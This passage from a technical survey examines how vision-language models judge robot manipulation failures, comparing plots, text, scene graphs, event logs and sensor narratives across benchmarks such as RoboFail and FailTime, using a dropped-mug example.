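A plot of the gripper's opening over 12 seconds shows a flat line at 14 millimetres from the grasp onwards, with a sudden jump at 8.6 seconds. A vision-language model can see this shape without reading 180 numbers, but it has to estimate exact values and times from the axes, and it can mix up lines or misread the scale. If the mug's height in metres shares an axis with the gripper's opening in millimetres, the height looks like a flat line at zero. Rescaling every curve to fill the plot fixes this but makes a 2-millimetre tremor look like a full release.

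*Plots Unlock Time-Series Understanding in Multimodal Models* (2024) found early on that models did better with plots than with number lists. Newer comparisons are more mixed. None of them uses robot data, but all give a model the same measurements in both forms:

- Ni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Consistency to Complementarity*, ask about trends, noise, local changes and correlations in synthetic and real series.
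- Gwiazda, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSeriesExamAgent*, ask 197 questions about heart recordings.
- Zisling, Nochumsohn and colleagues (2026), in *Twice Upon a Time*, report results on TSRBench, which ranges from reading a signal to prediction and decision-making.
- Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ViSTA*, ask about intensive-care records, where measurements are irregular.

| Source | Model | Accuracy with number text (%) | Accuracy with plots (%) |
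|---|---|---|---|
| Ni and colleagues, real series | GPT-5.2 | 69.5 | 82.3 |
| Ni and colleagues, real series | Gemini 3 Pro | 80.3 | 86.6 |
| Gwiazda and colleagues | Gemma-3-27B | 42.1 | 49.7 |
| Zisling and colleagues | GPT-5 | 55.5 | 52.4 |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5 | 84.2 |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna | 80.3 | 74.1 |

Ni and colleagues' figures are for multiple-choice questions. Part of the disagreement comes from the type of question. On TSRBench, GPT-5 scored higher with plots than with text when it only had to perceive a pattern (78.0 versus 70.3 percent), but lower over the whole test. On Ni and colleagues' synthetic series, GPT-5.2 scored higher with text than with plots at giving exact trend values (93.0 versus 84.6 percent). For the mug, this suggests giving the judge a plot to notice that the gripper opened mid-carry, and numbers to tell when it opened.

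Whether text or images work better also depends on the length of the series. In *HEARTS* (2026), two models did worse with images than with text on health tasks with fewer than 1,000 data points. *KairosVL* (2026) reports the opposite for long lists of numbers, where models copied out large amounts of data, reasoned at length and became less accurate. The gripper's 180 readings are a short series, but the full record of the mug attempt is long, at about 5,000 numbers. Text may also work better than it used to, since Gao and colleagues' models are the newest in the table, but this remains a guess without a comparison of older and newer models on the same questions.

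How the plot is drawn can matter more than the choice between plot and text. GPT-4o answered 31.0 percent of Gwiazda and colleagues' heart questions correctly with a low-resolution plot, 40.1 percent with the numbers as text, and 44.2 percent with a sharp plot. In *CaTS-Bench* (2025), models relied more on values printed inside the plot than on the curve, so it may be worth adding a label such as "8.60 s" next to the jump. Supplying both plot and text didn't reliably help. On Ni and colleagues' real series, GPT-5.2 scored 79.4 percent with both and 82.3 percent with the plot alone.

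Readings can also be drawn on the camera image. *VisForce* (2026) draws force readings at the fingertips in the wrist camera's view, for a model that controls a robot. This shows where and when each force occurred, although a single frame can't show how the force changed over time.

A small trained network can convert the readings into vectors, called learned input tokens, instead of text or pictures. The language model processes these vectors alongside its words. In *Beyond Tokenization* (2026), this method gave a model with 0.6 billion parameters more accurate numerical predictions than the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2 made from written digits. However, the model needs special training, and people can't check the vectors by reading them.

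### Matching the clocks

All of these formats can mislead if the readings and frames come from different moments. The RL-SaLLM-F and Masked IRL prompts list steps without times, which does little harm because those models receive no images. When a model does receive images, position in a list does not reliably show which reading belongs to which frame. With ten frames spread evenly over the 12-second mug attempt, the seventh frame shows the scene at 8.0 seconds, but the seventh of 180 readings was taken at 0.4 seconds. Frames and readings both need timestamps from a shared clock, and the judge must be able to see them.

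Sensors also run at different rates. Suppose the gripper reports 100 times per second and the judge receives only those ten frames. If the software keeps one gripper reading per frame, the judge gets "closed" at 8.0 seconds and "open" at 9.3, and the moment of release is lost even though the sensor recorded it. Filling the gap with a straight line is worse, because it shows the gripper opening slowly over more than a second. Keeping the full-rate readings around any sudden change is better. Gao and colleagues handle irregular hospital data by giving their encoder the time of each measurement and the time since the last one of the same kind. A text format can also include both times.

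Suppose the gripper's timestamps run half a second late, so the release at 8.6 seconds is labelled 9.1. The frames show the mug falling at 8.7 seconds, while the readings still show a closed gripper. The attempt still counts as a failure, because the mug ends up on its side. But a judge could reasonably conclude that the mug slipped out of a closed gripper, and an engineer would then look for a weak grip instead of an early release command. A judge that dates the failure from the gripper log would also place it half a second late.

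A timing offset can even reverse the verdict. Suppose that in a successful attempt, the arm lowers the mug at 18 centimetres per second and the gripper opens just as the mug touches the tray. If the gripper's timestamps are half a second early relative to the mug's position, the combined record puts the release 9 centimetres above the tray, as in the failed attempt, and a judge that relies on the text would reject a successful placement.

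A constant offset between camera and gripper timestamps is easy to correct if both streams record the same event. For example, if the camera shows the fingers stopping on the mug's handle at 4.2 seconds and the gripper readings put the stop at 4.7, subtracting half a second from every gripper timestamp aligns the two. Comparing another shared event near the end of the attempt shows whether the clocks have drifted apart.

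## What do scene graphs and event logs add?

The mug attempt is 180 time steps of images and numbers. A scene graph reduces one moment to a few relations, such as "mug above tray", and an event log keeps only the moments when something changes. But software usually computes both from camera images that the judge could examine directly, so it isn't obvious why they should help.

### From pixels to relations

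Many later systems follow the method from Liu and colleagues' *REFLECT*, which uses colour and depth images to place each detected object in space as a cloud of points. For objects that change state, such as a microwave, the method crops the image and uses CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, to pick a label like "open" or "closed" from a fixed list.

Geometric rules then assign the relations. Two objects count as touching if their point clouds come within 5 centimetres of each other. A touching object is "inside" another if more than half of its points lie within the other's outer hull. It is "on top of" the other if more than 70 percent of its points lie over the other's footprint and more than 70 percent lie above the other's highest edge. For objects 5 to 40 centimetres apart, the software draws an arrow between their centres and scales it to length 1. The relation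 is "above" or "below" if the arrow's vertical part is over 0.9, and "left" or "right" if its sideways part is over 0.8. Objects within 10 centimetres that match no other rule are "near" each other.

At 8.0 seconds, the mug's centre is about 15 centimetres higher than the tray's. If the mug is 3 centimetres to one side, the vertical part of the arrow is 15/√(15² + 3²) = 0.98, and the graph records "mug above tray". If the mug is 12 centimetres to one side but still over a large tray, the vertical part is 0.78 and the sideways part is 0.62, so the graph records "mug near tray".

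The relation that the graph records after the mug lands depends just as much on the rules. If the tray is flat, the toppled mug is "on top of" it. If the tray has a 3-centimetre rim, roughly 60 percent of the mug's surface lies above the rim and 40 percent below it. Neither share is large enough to count as "on top of" or "inside", so the graph again records only "near".

### From graphs to a log

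To make a log, the software compares each graph with the previous one and writes a line when they differ. Here are the rules applied to the fall, for a flat tray and a gripper that counts as open above 20 millimetres:

| Time (s) | Gap between mug and tray (cm) | Relations in the graph | New line in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.53 | 9 | Mug inside gripper, mug above tray | – |
| 8.60 | 9 | Mug inside gripper, mug above tray | – |
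| 8.67 | 8 | Gripper empty, mug above tray | Gripper released mug |
| 8.73 | 3 | Gripper empty, mug on top of tray | Mug on top of tray |
| 8.80 | 0 | Gripper empty, mug on top of tray | – |

The event log reduces five moments to two lines. The entry at 8.67 seconds is very useful because it shows a mug in mid-air with nothing holding it. The next line records contact too early, while the mug is still 3 centimetres up, because the rules treat anything within 5 centimetres as touching. For the same reason, a robot that drops the mug from 4 centimetres up produces the same log as one that sets it down gently.

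### How REFLECT searches for a failure

Before REFLECT, *Semantic-Based Explainable AI* (Das and Chernova, 2021) used scene graphs to tell untrained users why a robot couldn't pick something up. Listing every relation around the object made the cause hard to find, so Das and Chernova trained a ranking step to choose the relevant relations. REFLECT uses a simpler filter that keeps the objects named in the robot's plan and anything spatially related to them.

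REFLECT's main idea was to describe an attempt at three levels of detail:

- The sensory summary holds a scene graph for every frame and a label for every sound. The software discards quiet stretches of audio and matches each remaining clip to a fixed list, which includes "something drops" and "water runs in sink".
- The event summary describes selected frames in text. A frame qualifies if the graph has changed, a sound starts or stops, or the robot finishes a step of its plan.
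- The subgoal summary keeps only the observation at the end of each step.

The search starts with the subgoal summary, where GPT-4 answers yes or no to whether the robot achieved each subgoal. At the first "no", it receives the event summary up to that moment and explains what went wrong. In the example of the dropped pot, "put pot on fourth stove burner" fails at 0:44 because the gripper is empty. GPT-4 traces the failure to the event summary's entry at 0:36, which lists an empty gripper, the pot on a countertop and the sound of something dropping.

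If every subgoal passes but the task still failed, GPT-4 receives the plan and the final state of the scene and looks for a mistake in the plan. In another attempt, GPT-4 found that the robot had put the pot on the fourth burner but switched on the second.

This search would probably fail on the mug attempt. The subgoal "put mug on tray" would pass, since the graph records that the mug is on top of the tray but not that it is on its side. GPT-4 would then look for a fault in a good plan, because the prompt states that every action succeeded. The event summary might well contain "something drops", but the search doesn't use the summary at that stage.

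### What the RoboFail results support

Liu and colleagues tested REFLECT on RoboFail, a dataset they built to test it. RoboFail has 100 simulated failures in ten household tasks, with the faults inserted by hand. It also has 30 real failures, recorded while a person steered a robot arm around a toy kitchen. Human raters judged whether each explanation was correct and informative. Every recording is a failure, so the test can't measure how often REFLECT would report a failure in a successful attempt.

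In simulation, the raters accepted 88.4 percent of explanations for execution failures, such as a dropped object, and 84.2 percent of those for planning failures. After execution failures, the robot's corrected plans succeeded 79.1 percent of the time with an explanation and 41.9 percent without one. But the scene graphs were nearly perfect, since they relied on the simulator's own data.

On the real recordings the software had to detect everything itself:

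| Version tested on real failures | Execution failures explained (%) | Execution failures located in time (%) | Planning failures explained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full REFLECT | 68.8 | 93.8 | 78.6 |
| No sound | 50.0 | 68.8 | 78.6 |
| Subgoal summary only | 56.3 | 62.5 | 71.4 |
| No step-by-step search | 43.8 | 81.3 | 71.4 |
| Summary written by a language model | 37.5 | 75.0 | 64.3 |
| Captions from an image model, BLIP2 | 6.3 | 25.0 | 35.7 |

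The percentages correspond to 16 execution failures and 14 planning failures, so removing sound meant three fewer explanations. Sound also differs in kind from the graphs, because a microphone can record a fall that the camera misses. But it isn't always available. *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) had to run REFLECT without audio because the robot had no microphone.

Step-by-step search also made a large difference, apparently because a judge needs a good way to find the relevant line in a long log. With the same summaries, GPT-4 explained 11 of the 16 execution failures when it used this search and 7 when it didn't.

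The comparison with BLIP2 is the only one that replaces the graphs, and BLIP2 is a weak baseline. For one frame, BLIP2 wrote that a robot was holding a bowl in a kitchen, while REFLECT's text recorded an open fridge and an apple inside a white bowl. No version had a model produce an explanation directly from the frames. The ablations therefore show that detailed text works better than vague text, but they do not test whether it works better than images.

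### The same failures without a graph

In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro frames from RoboFail recordings and the robot's action plan. A second language model compared Gemini's explanations with the experts' and accepted 76 percent in simulation and 56.7 percent on real robots. REFLECT's raters accepted 22 of 30 explanations (73 percent) on real robots, but the two results aren't comparable because REFLECT had sound and human graders, while Gemini received frames chosen around the known moment of failure.

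A more informative comparison within the study is between two ways of choosing frames. The software either sent one frame per second, or started at the failure and kept a frame only when it differed enough from the last one kept. With the second method, the share of explanations accepted rose from 66 to 76 percent in simulation and from 41.7 to 56.7 percent on the real recordings. The real-robot gain is only four or five recordings, and a measure of text similarity barely changed. Still, the comparison suggests that leaving out uneventful stretches, which is much of what an event log does, can help without a scene graph.

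### Comparing a scene with successful runs

REFLECT asks a language model whether a graph looks right. Yu, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *Scene Graph-Guided Proactive Replanning for Failure-Resilient Embodied Agents*, compare it with graphs from successful runs instead. Before each step of the plan, the software calculates three scores between 0 and 1:

- how well the objects and their states match
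- what share of all the relations in either graph appears in both
- how similar the number of connections per object is

It averages the three, and if no successful run reaches 0.9, GPT-4o receives both graphs, explains the mismatch and revises the plan.

Suppose that in successful runs, just before the robot places the mug, the scene contains a mug, a gripper and an empty tray, with one relation, "mug inside gripper". The current scene also has a cup on the tray, which adds an object and a relation. Three of the four objects match, for a score of 0.75, and one of the two relations matches, for a score of 0.50. Even with a perfect third score, the average is at most 0.75, which is low enough for the system to revise the plan. It would do so whether the cup blocks the mug's place or stands out of the way in a corner.

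On RoboFail's 100 simulated failures, this method raised an alarm in 94.0 percent of cases and did better than comparing whole images, captions or object counts. Without the relation score, the rate fell to 70.3 percent. This suggests that explicit relations help, but the test contains only failures, so an alarm that always rings would score 100 percent. Removing a low score also raises the average while the threshold stays at 0.9. In the cup example, dropping the relation score lifts the average from 0.75 to 0.88, just below the threshold. Some of the drop in alarms may therefore come from an effectively more lenient threshold rather than from lost information.

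### KITE: pictures and structured text together

REFLECT's language model worked from text alone, but *KITE* (Hosseinzadeh, Wong and Dayoub, 2026) gives a VLM both images and a structured description of the scene. It selects up to eight keyframes, mostly at peaks of image motion. A detector marks up to five objects in each keyframe, and a depth model estimates which are nearer, so KITE needs no depth camera. The VLM receives the marked keyframes, a simple overhead map of the scene for each one, and text listing the spatial relations, the robot's features and changes in contact.

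No sensor measures this contact. The text records a gain of contact if the outlines of gripper and object overlap clearly more than in the previous keyframe and their centres are closer. It records a loss if the outlines overlap clearly less and the centres are farther apart, and anything else counts as stable. A mug that slips 2 centimetres in the gripper would probably count as stable. The map shows the scene from above, so a mug 9 centimetres over the tray appears in the same place as a mug standing on it, and KITE's relations don't include "on top of" or "inside".

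Hosseinzadeh and colleagues tested KITE on RoboFAC, using the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with and without the added structure:

| Question | Simulation, keyframes only | Simulation, KITE | Real robots, keyframes only | Real robots, KITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the attempt fail? | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| What kind of failure was it? | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Where in the attempt did it happen? | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

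KITE's gains in simulation are large, but at least one baseline is suspiciously weak. Without KITE, the 3B version of the same model located 51 percent of simulated failures, almost as many as the 7B version did with it. On real robots, the gains range from 1 to 5 points.

The ablation can't isolate the scene graph's effect. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues removed the maps but kept all the text, including the list of relations, so that list's contribution is unknown. Removing the maps mainly hurt the written explanations. Replacing the motion-based keyframes with evenly spaced ones did more damage overall, so choosing the right moments seems to have helped more than drawing the layout.

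### Can a second description of the same picture help?

A scene graph computed from the judge's own images adds no new evidence, but it may still help by spelling out relations a model might overlook and by condensing a long recording. The keyframe results from Gupta and Hosseinzadeh's teams support the benefit of condensing. The evidence that explicit relations help is more mixed.

The plainest test with a VLM concerns choosing between robot paths, which is easier to score than judging a whole attempt. In Wu, Zhang and Brandão (2026), in *Evaluating VLMs' Spatial Reasoning Over Robot Motion*, a user gives an instruction such as staying away from a window, and the model picks the path that fits. The team compared four ways of asking, on 126 navigation problems:

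| What the model receives | Accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|
| One picture with all paths drawn as coloured dots | 71.4% |
| The same picture, plus a structured description that the model writes first | No improvement |
| A separate picture for each path, scored one at a time | Lower |
| Rows of screenshots of the robot moving | Slightly above random choice |

The description lists the objects, their features and their relations, much like a scene graph. The paper gives the description's exact score only in a bar chart. Wu and colleagues suspect that the extra text is redundant because large models already keep track of a picture's contents. A simpler reason is that the model wrote the description from the same picture, so the description would repeat anything the model had misread. A separate detector might do better. Plain measurement might too, since the models often failed to pick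 the shortest path, which ordinary path-planning software can calculate exactly.

*Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) reports a more favourable result, using a small trained network instead of a language model. The network learns how objects move in successful runs and raises an alarm when they move differently. One version received only each object's position over time. Another also received the distance and direction between every pair of objects, which can be calculated from the positions.

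The team scored both with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for guessing. On a table-setting task, where the errors mostly concern the objects' relative positions, the added relations raised the score from 0.49 to 0.73. On waste sorting, where an object's own path usually reveals the error, the score fell slightly, from 0.57 to 0.53. A network with random connections between objects still reached 0.62 on table setting, so about half of the improvement there came from other differences in design. The table-setting test also had only 21 episodes.

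These results suggest that graphs help mainly when success depends on how objects are arranged and the judge has trouble working out the arrangement on its own. Even then, part of the gain may come from directing the judge to the relevant part of the scene, which Navasardyan and colleagues did by cropping the frames.

### When the detector is wrong

A scene graph contains every mistake made by the software that built it. In Robot-WATCHDOG, a VLM finds the objects in the first frame and a tracker follows them. The VLM did this correctly in 92.4 percent of 341 episodes, or 94.4 percent when it was queried again after incomplete answers. When started from correct positions, the tracker followed 98.3 percent of objects without losing them. These rates are good, but even with repeated queries, about one episode in 18 begins with a missing, misnamed or misplaced object, and the error carries into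 every later graph.

Scene graphs can also get the relations between objects wrong. Das and Chernova gave their model the true outlines and names of all objects, and it still labelled only 84.9 percent of relations correctly. It confused labels with similar meanings, and its most common wrong answer for "in" was "on". If such errors were independent, a graph with four relations would be entirely correct only about half the time.

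General-purpose VLMs do even worse at this task. *EmbodimentSemantic* (Jaber, Refinath and colleagues, 2026) had ten models write scene graphs from simulated robot images and compared them with the simulator's data using the F1 score, which combines the share of written relations that are correct with the share of true relations found. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.57 with a fixed camera and 0.38 with a camera on the robot's wrist. It used nearly all the right kinds of relation but often attached them to the wrong objects. Containment and support were among the hardest relations across the models, and a judge needs these to decide whether a mug is on a tray. The test may be too harsh, because the images were only 128 pixels wide and "left" and "front" followed the simulator's axes instead of the camera's view.

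Errors can also occur when an object leaves the camera's view. Suppose the dropped mug rolls off the tray and out of sight. REFLECT deletes a vanished object from its stored scene only if the robot is interacting with it. The gripper has already let go, so the stored mug stays at its last observed position, and the final state still lists "mug on top of tray". A judge that reads only the text could not tell that this line is out of date.

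Text also tends to leave out uncertainty. A detector may be 51 or 99 percent confident that an object is a mug, but the text is "mug on top of tray" either way. KITE keeps some of this information by drawing less certain objects as smaller circles on its map. Sending the frames along with the graph can help a judge notice errors in the text, although some models rely on the text even when the picture contradicts it.

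### Commands are not outcomes

A robot's controller logs what the software told the robot to do, and often that the command finished. An entry such as "Close gripper: complete" means that the fingers have stopped moving, whether they closed on a mug or on nothing.

*Skeptic* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the trouble this can cause. In its experiments, a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, writes programs for a robot and revises them after failures. In one attempt, the gripper missed a drawer handle and closed on nothing, but the software reported the closure as complete. When the drawer didn't move, the model concluded that it was mechanically blocked, and then gave up on a second task with that drawer for the same reason.

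The proposed event log compares each command with its measured effect and labels the source of every entry. After a failed attempt to grasp a bowl, the log records the gripper sensor's reading that the jaws closed to 4.0 millimetres. It also records that the depth camera detected no surface between the fingers, and that the nearest surface was 2.6 centimetres beyond them. The log labels its conclusion, an empty grasp, "inferred", so the model can check it against the two measurements. Similarly, for movement, the log may record that a fifth of the pixels where an object used to be now show something farther away, and mark "lifted" as an inference.

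With the full method, the number of tasks that the model wrongly declared impossible fell from 19.5 to 8.5 out of 60, averaged over two complete runs. Success on a set of 80 tasks rose from 63.4 to 78.3 percent. These gains can't be attributed to the log alone, because the method also sets stricter rules for which lessons the model may reuse. The model was also repairing its own programs, so the figures don't measure how accurately it judges other robots' attempts.

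Commands are still valuable evidence about causes. For the mug, the same fall could have three different explanations:

| Command log at 8.6 s | Measured gripper opening | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| "Open gripper" | Rises from 14 to 46 mm | The program released the mug too early |
| No command | Rises from 14 to 46 mm | The gripper lost power or something forced it open |
| No command | Falls from 14 to 0 mm | The mug slipped out and the fingers closed on air |

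The camera might show much the same thing in all three cases, particularly if the mug hides the fingers. If the log combines the command and the measurement into a single entry, "gripper opened", a judge can't use it to tell the first two causes apart, although one requires a change to the program and the other a repair.

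## Does measured robot motion help a judge find when and why an attempt failed?

Commands and gripper readings can separate causes of failure that look identical on camera, but a judge also has to use them well. The most direct test of this is ProTracer, a method that Dong and colleagues published in September 2026 with FailTime, a set of recordings in which annotators marked when each failure began. ProTracer needs no training. It prompts an existing VLM with camera frames and a written account of the robot's motion to determine whether the attempt failed, when, how and why.

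An engineer who knows that an attempt went wrong at 8.6 seconds can keep the first eight seconds as training data and discard the rest. Failure times are also useful for building tests. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether robots can recover from their own mistakes. A VLM, Qwen3.5-27B, estimated when each failure happened from video, and software then looked up the simulator's exact state at that time to create the scene the robot has to recover from. If the model placed a mug's fall half a second too early, the test could begin with the mug still in the gripper and nothing to recover from.

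### The recordings and their labels

FailTime's short attempts come from ViFailback, a collection that Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) present in *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols*. It contains 5,202 real attempts by a two-armed robot, 4,545 of which failed. People steered the robot in all but 207 attempts. Human operators are unlikely to fail that often by accident, so many of the failures were probably deliberate, which may make them easier to spot.

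In ViFailback's multiple-choice questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged whether an attempt had succeeded 93 percent of the time, but it picked the frame that signalled the coming failure only 48 percent of the time.

Dong and colleagues annotated 1,539 of these attempts, which last 12 seconds on average. They also recorded 100 longer ones, averaging 54 seconds, on two kinds of two-armed robot. Six annotators, who saw the sensor readings alongside the video, spent more than 120 hours on the labels. The times they marked for the onset of failure differed by 50 milliseconds on average, so the labels are consistent enough to support a strict score, the share of failures whose onset a judge places within half a second of the label.

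### Reducing motion to symbols

ProTracer starts with the robot's readings rather than its cameras. For each arm and time step, it keeps two symbols. The first records whether the gripper is opening (+), closing (−) or still (0), and the second records whether the hand is moving (1) or not (0). The software discards speed and distance at this point because a new stage of a task usually begins when the gripper or arm starts or stops moving.

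Suppose the arm halts over the tray, releases the mug, and then begins to lower its empty gripper. Ten time steps around the release might look like this, with a stray 1 at 8.73 seconds where the arm shook:

| Time (s) | 8.33 | 8.40 | 8.47 | 8.53 | 8.60 | 8.67 | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.87 | 8.93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper opening (mm) | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 16 | 26 | 36 | 46 | 46 | 46 |
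| Gripper symbol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | + | + | + | + | 0 | 0 |
| Hand symbol | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The software then looks for segments in which the symbols barely change. It measures how uneven a segment is with a cost:

C(s, e) = Σ_c min_v (number of steps t, from s to e − 1, where x(t, c) ≠ v)

Here x(t, c) is the symbol in row c at step t, and v is any symbol that the row can contain. The cost is the number of steps that differ from the most common symbol in their row, added up over all rows. Before any cuts, the gripper row in the example has six 0s and four +s, so four steps differ. The hand row has seven 1s and three 0s, so three steps differ, and the total cost is 7.

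Cutting just before 8.60 and 8.87 seconds gives three segments. The first and last are uniform and cost 0. The middle one costs 1 because of the stray symbol, so the total falls from 7 to 1.

Extra cuts never raise this total, so the cost alone would favour cutting around every stray symbol. ProTracer therefore uses PELT, a method that Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011) introduced in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*. It adds a fixed penalty for each cut and finds the lowest sum. With a penalty of 1, the example gives:

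| Number of cuts | Lowest segment cost | Penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Two cuts score best, and they mark when the gripper starts and stops opening. Isolating the stray symbol would take two more cuts, which would add 2 to the penalty but save only 1.

Ten steps can be cut in 512 ways, and the 180 steps of the full attempt can be cut in more than 10^53. PELT finds the best way without trying them all. It moves through the recording, stores the lowest sum for everything up to each step, and drops any earlier position that can no longer be the best place for the latest cut.

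If too many segments remain, ProTracer removes boundaries one at a time, starting with the one whose removal raises the cost least. In the example, removing the first boundary would add 6 to the cost and removing the second would add 4, so ProTracer removes the second and keeps the first, which marks the start of the release. The limit is eight segments for short attempts and 39 for long ones, though on average 6.8 and 19.5 remain.

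*Q-attention* (James and Davison, 2021) already chose keyframes from robot motion, marking them in demonstrations wherever the gripper changed state or the robot almost stopped. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) uses similar cuts but treats them only as proposals, since motion alone can't settle where one subtask ends and the next begins. The gripper also opens at the end of a successful placement, so its opening alone doesn't show that an attempt failed. When a robot gets stuck, FailTime puts the onset of failure at the end of a time limit, and the robot's readings may not change at that moment.

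### From segments to a diagnosis

ProTracer gives each segment a start and end time, one or more keyframes, and a sensor narrative. For the mug, the narrative might be "8.60–8.80 s: gripper opens from 14 to 46 mm; hand still; no wrist rotation". Fixed rules produce this text from the gripper's opening, the hand's displacement and the wrist's rotation, and merge very short movements. Dong and colleagues call the text hallucination-free because no model writes it, but it can still be wrong if a threshold is wrong, as the LAMS templates showed.

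The VLM then runs twice, which costs about nine cents per attempt. In the first call, it describes the keyframes from the available cameras, using a vocabulary of objects, actions and relations drawn from the task. In the second, it uses these descriptions, the instruction, the sensor narratives and the list of ten failure types to reconstruct the sequence of events and give its diagnosis.

The published list of inputs for the second call includes descriptions of the frames but not the frames themselves. If the first call's description places the mug "on the tray" but omits that it is lying on its side, the second call apparently receives no image that would show this.

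### What the readings added on short attempts

Most of the judges in the main comparison use Gemini-3.1-pro. The plain version receives one video frame per second from several cameras. The "raw readings" version also receives a file of numbers in named columns.

| Judge, short attempts | Onset within 0.5 s (%) | Mean onset error (s) | Success or failure correct (%) | Failure type correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
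| KITE, using Gemini | 14.53 | 1.75 | 96.26 | 35.71 |
| Gemini, video only | 27.83 | 1.32 | 95.82 | 49.51 |
| ViFailback-8B | 46.06 | 1.10 | 97.80 | 57.64 |
| Gemini, video and raw readings | 48.03 | 0.90 | 98.24 | 60.34 |
| ProTracer | 71.18 | 0.59 | 99.34 | 72.91 |

Attaching the file of raw readings raised Gemini's score for identifying when the failure began by 20 points, and its score for identifying the type of failure by almost 11. ProTracer's processing added another 23 points to the first score. The raw readings are clearly useful here, but how the judge receives them matters about as much as whether it has them.

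The video-only score may understate how well a judge can do from images. At one frame per second, a judge that always named the first frame showing something wrong would be up to a second late and would meet the half-second limit only about half the time. A higher frame rate might have narrowed the gap, but Dong and colleagues report no run with one.

KITE does surprisingly poorly, scoring below the same Gemini model with ordinary video. Careless setup probably doesn't explain this, because all three people who wrote KITE also worked on ProTracer. But Hosseinzadeh and colleagues designed KITE to pick out a frame, and its prompt had to be changed for the new test so that it would return a time. ViFailback-8B does much better, but Zeng and colleagues trained it on other attempts from the same collection, which gave it the advantage of familiar robots and tasks.

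The success-or-failure column has little room for improvement. Its percentages are consistent with a test set of 406 failures and 49 successes, so a judge that always answered "failure" would score 89 percent. Scoring failures and successes separately also leaves almost no room, because ProTracer recognised 99.26 percent of the failures and every success. These attempts are evidently much easier to judge than FailBench's, where the best single model had a balanced accuracy of 0.77.

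### Taking away the sensors or the pictures

To find out what each input contributes, Dong and colleagues removed them in turn:

| Version, short attempts | Onset within 0.5 s (%) | Mean onset error (s) | Success or failure correct (%) | Failure type correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ProTracer | 71.18 | 0.59 | 99.34 | 72.91 |
| Without sensors | 30.79 | 1.18 | 98.24 | 57.39 |
| Without vision | 23.65 | 1.88 | 90.33 | 15.02 |

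Removing the sensor data lowered the judge's score by 40 points on identifying when a failure began, but by only about one point on detecting whether an attempt failed. Removing the images lowered its score on identifying the type of failure by 58 points, leaving it not far above random guessing among ten categories. This judge uses sensor data mainly to find when an attempt failed and images mainly to determine what went wrong.

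The sensors alone dated failures less accurately than the images alone, as the onset column shows, which complicates that division. The readings give exact times for every grasp, release and stop, but they don't show which of those events was the mistake. For the mug, the gripper log would show much the same opening whether the tray was 9 centimetres below or directly underneath. The judge can see from a picture of the toppled mug that the release matters, then use the log to date it to 8.60 seconds.

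Sensor data also improved scores for identifying the failure type by about 15 points. This makes sense because several of the ten types, such as closing errors and use of the wrong gripper, directly concern the gripper.

*Proprioception Enhances Vision Language Model in Generating Captions and Subtask Segmentations* (Suzuki, Shimizu and Ogata, 2025) is a smaller and older study with a similar pattern. GPT-4V described 22 simulated recordings of a robot opening a door or moving a cereal box. Adding joint angles and hand positions made no difference to how well the model named the object and the action in the door task, but it did lead the model to include directions such as "downward". The model still had trouble with subtle changes over time.

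### Can motion alone expose a false success?

Without vision, ProTracer scores 90.33 percent on detection, but it gets only five more attempts right than always answering "failure" would. FailTime therefore gives little evidence that a judge can tell from motion data whether an attempt succeeded.

Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, tested this more directly in simulation. A two-armed robot passed a cube from one hand to the other or inserted a peg in a socket, with small random changes to the objects' positions and friction. Bedi kept only attempts that had passed the robot's own check, 500 per task, and trained small classifiers to find those that had actually failed. One classifier received 39 statistics about joint velocities, and the other received three numbers giving the object's position and size in the final image.

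| Task | False successes found from joint data (%) | False successes found from the final image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a cube | 97 | 99 |
| Inserting a peg | 65 | 94 |

A failed cube transfer changes the weight on the arm, which shows up in the joints. A badly inserted peg leaves a weaker trace.

Even the 65 percent is probably too high for a real robot. The simulator added no sensor noise, and the velocity differences that distinguished the failures were often around one part in a thousand. The scripted controller also had access to the peg's position and steered towards it, so the arm's path revealed how far the peg had been moved. Bedi therefore treats the joint-data figures as upper limits. The classifiers were trained for each task, so the experiment measures what information the signals contain, not how well a VLM could interpret them.

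### How much does the choice of frames matter?

ProTracer uses the readings both to choose keyframes and to write the narratives. Dong and colleagues separated the two uses by changing only how keyframes are chosen. One alternative picks moments of strong motion in the video, and the other runs change-point detection on the actual gripper and hand values instead of symbols.

| Method of choosing frames | Onset within 0.5 s (%) | Mean onset error (s) | Failure type correct (%) | Action boundaries found (%) |
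|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion in the video | 66.50 | 0.73 | 64.78 | 40.80 |
| Change points in the actual values | 66.26 | 0.79 | 66.50 | 55.28 |
| Change points in the symbols | 71.18 | 0.59 | 72.91 | 69.68 |

The last column comes from a separate check on 50 attempts in which people had marked where each action began and ended. A boundary counted as found if the software placed a cut within half a second of it. The symbolic method was clearly the best of the three at finding these boundaries, though the measure doesn't penalise extra cuts. This is probably because a broad sweep of the arm produces large numbers that can mask a small movement of the gripper, whereas the symbols give both the same weight.

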